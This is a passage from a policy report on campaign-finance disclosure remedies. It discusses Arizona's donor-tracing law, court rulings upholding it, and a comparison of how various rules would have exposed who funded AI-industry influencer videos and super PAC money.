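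Arizona already has a stricter law. In 2022, 72% of its voters approved the Voters' Right to Know Act, which makes groups trace large gifts back to their original source. The law applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising and related costs in statewide campaigns, or $25,000 in other campaigns, and covers original donations above $5,000, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona*. If Chorus had bought that much campaign advertising under such a law, naming the Sixteen Thirty Fund as its source of money would not have been enough.

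Requiring gifts to be traced to their source appears to be constitutional, at least for election spending. Christie (2026) reports in *Arizona Supreme Court upholds anti-'dark money' disclosure law* that the state's highest court upheld its disclosure law in June 2026 but told a trial judge to consider one remaining claim. A federal appeals court rejected another challenge in September, according to News From The States' *Arizona’s voter-approved dark money law defeats First Amendment challenge in appellate ruling* (2026).

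The table compares what each remedy would have revealed if it had applied nationally in 2026.

| Remedy | The China videos | Money that nonprofits pass to super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act | Nothing, because they name no candidate | Donors of $10,000 or more to the account that paid |
| Arizona's law | Nothing, because it covers only campaigns | Original sources of gifts above $5,000 |
| Sponsor's name on paid posts | Build American AI's name | Nothing |
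| Voluntary disclosure | Any donors the nonprofit or the donors chose to name | The same |

Neither donor law would have identified who paid for the influencers. Campaign Legal Center also wants to end the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit on elections, but a cap on election spending wouldn't have affected the videos either.

A label would have given viewers the most information with the least intrusion on donors, because it names the sponsor while they are watching and leaves donors anonymous. To reveal the donors as well, Congress would need to extend disclosure rules to paid advertising about policy. Such a law would face a harder test in court than Arizona's did, and under *Bonta* it would probably have to be narrow. It could apply only to groups that spend heavily on advertising, cover only very large gifts, and exempt donors who can show a real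 risk of harm. Even a threshold of $100,000 would have covered every outside donor in the super PACs' reports.

Voluntary disclosure needs no new law and could still identify the donors behind a campaign that is already over. Anthropic has shown that a company can announce a gift to a 501(c)(4) unprompted. But its first announcement left out the restriction on elections, and donors who volunteer information can choose what to omit. Build American AI could help clear OpenAI without naming anyone else by letting an independent auditor check whether OpenAI appears in its records.
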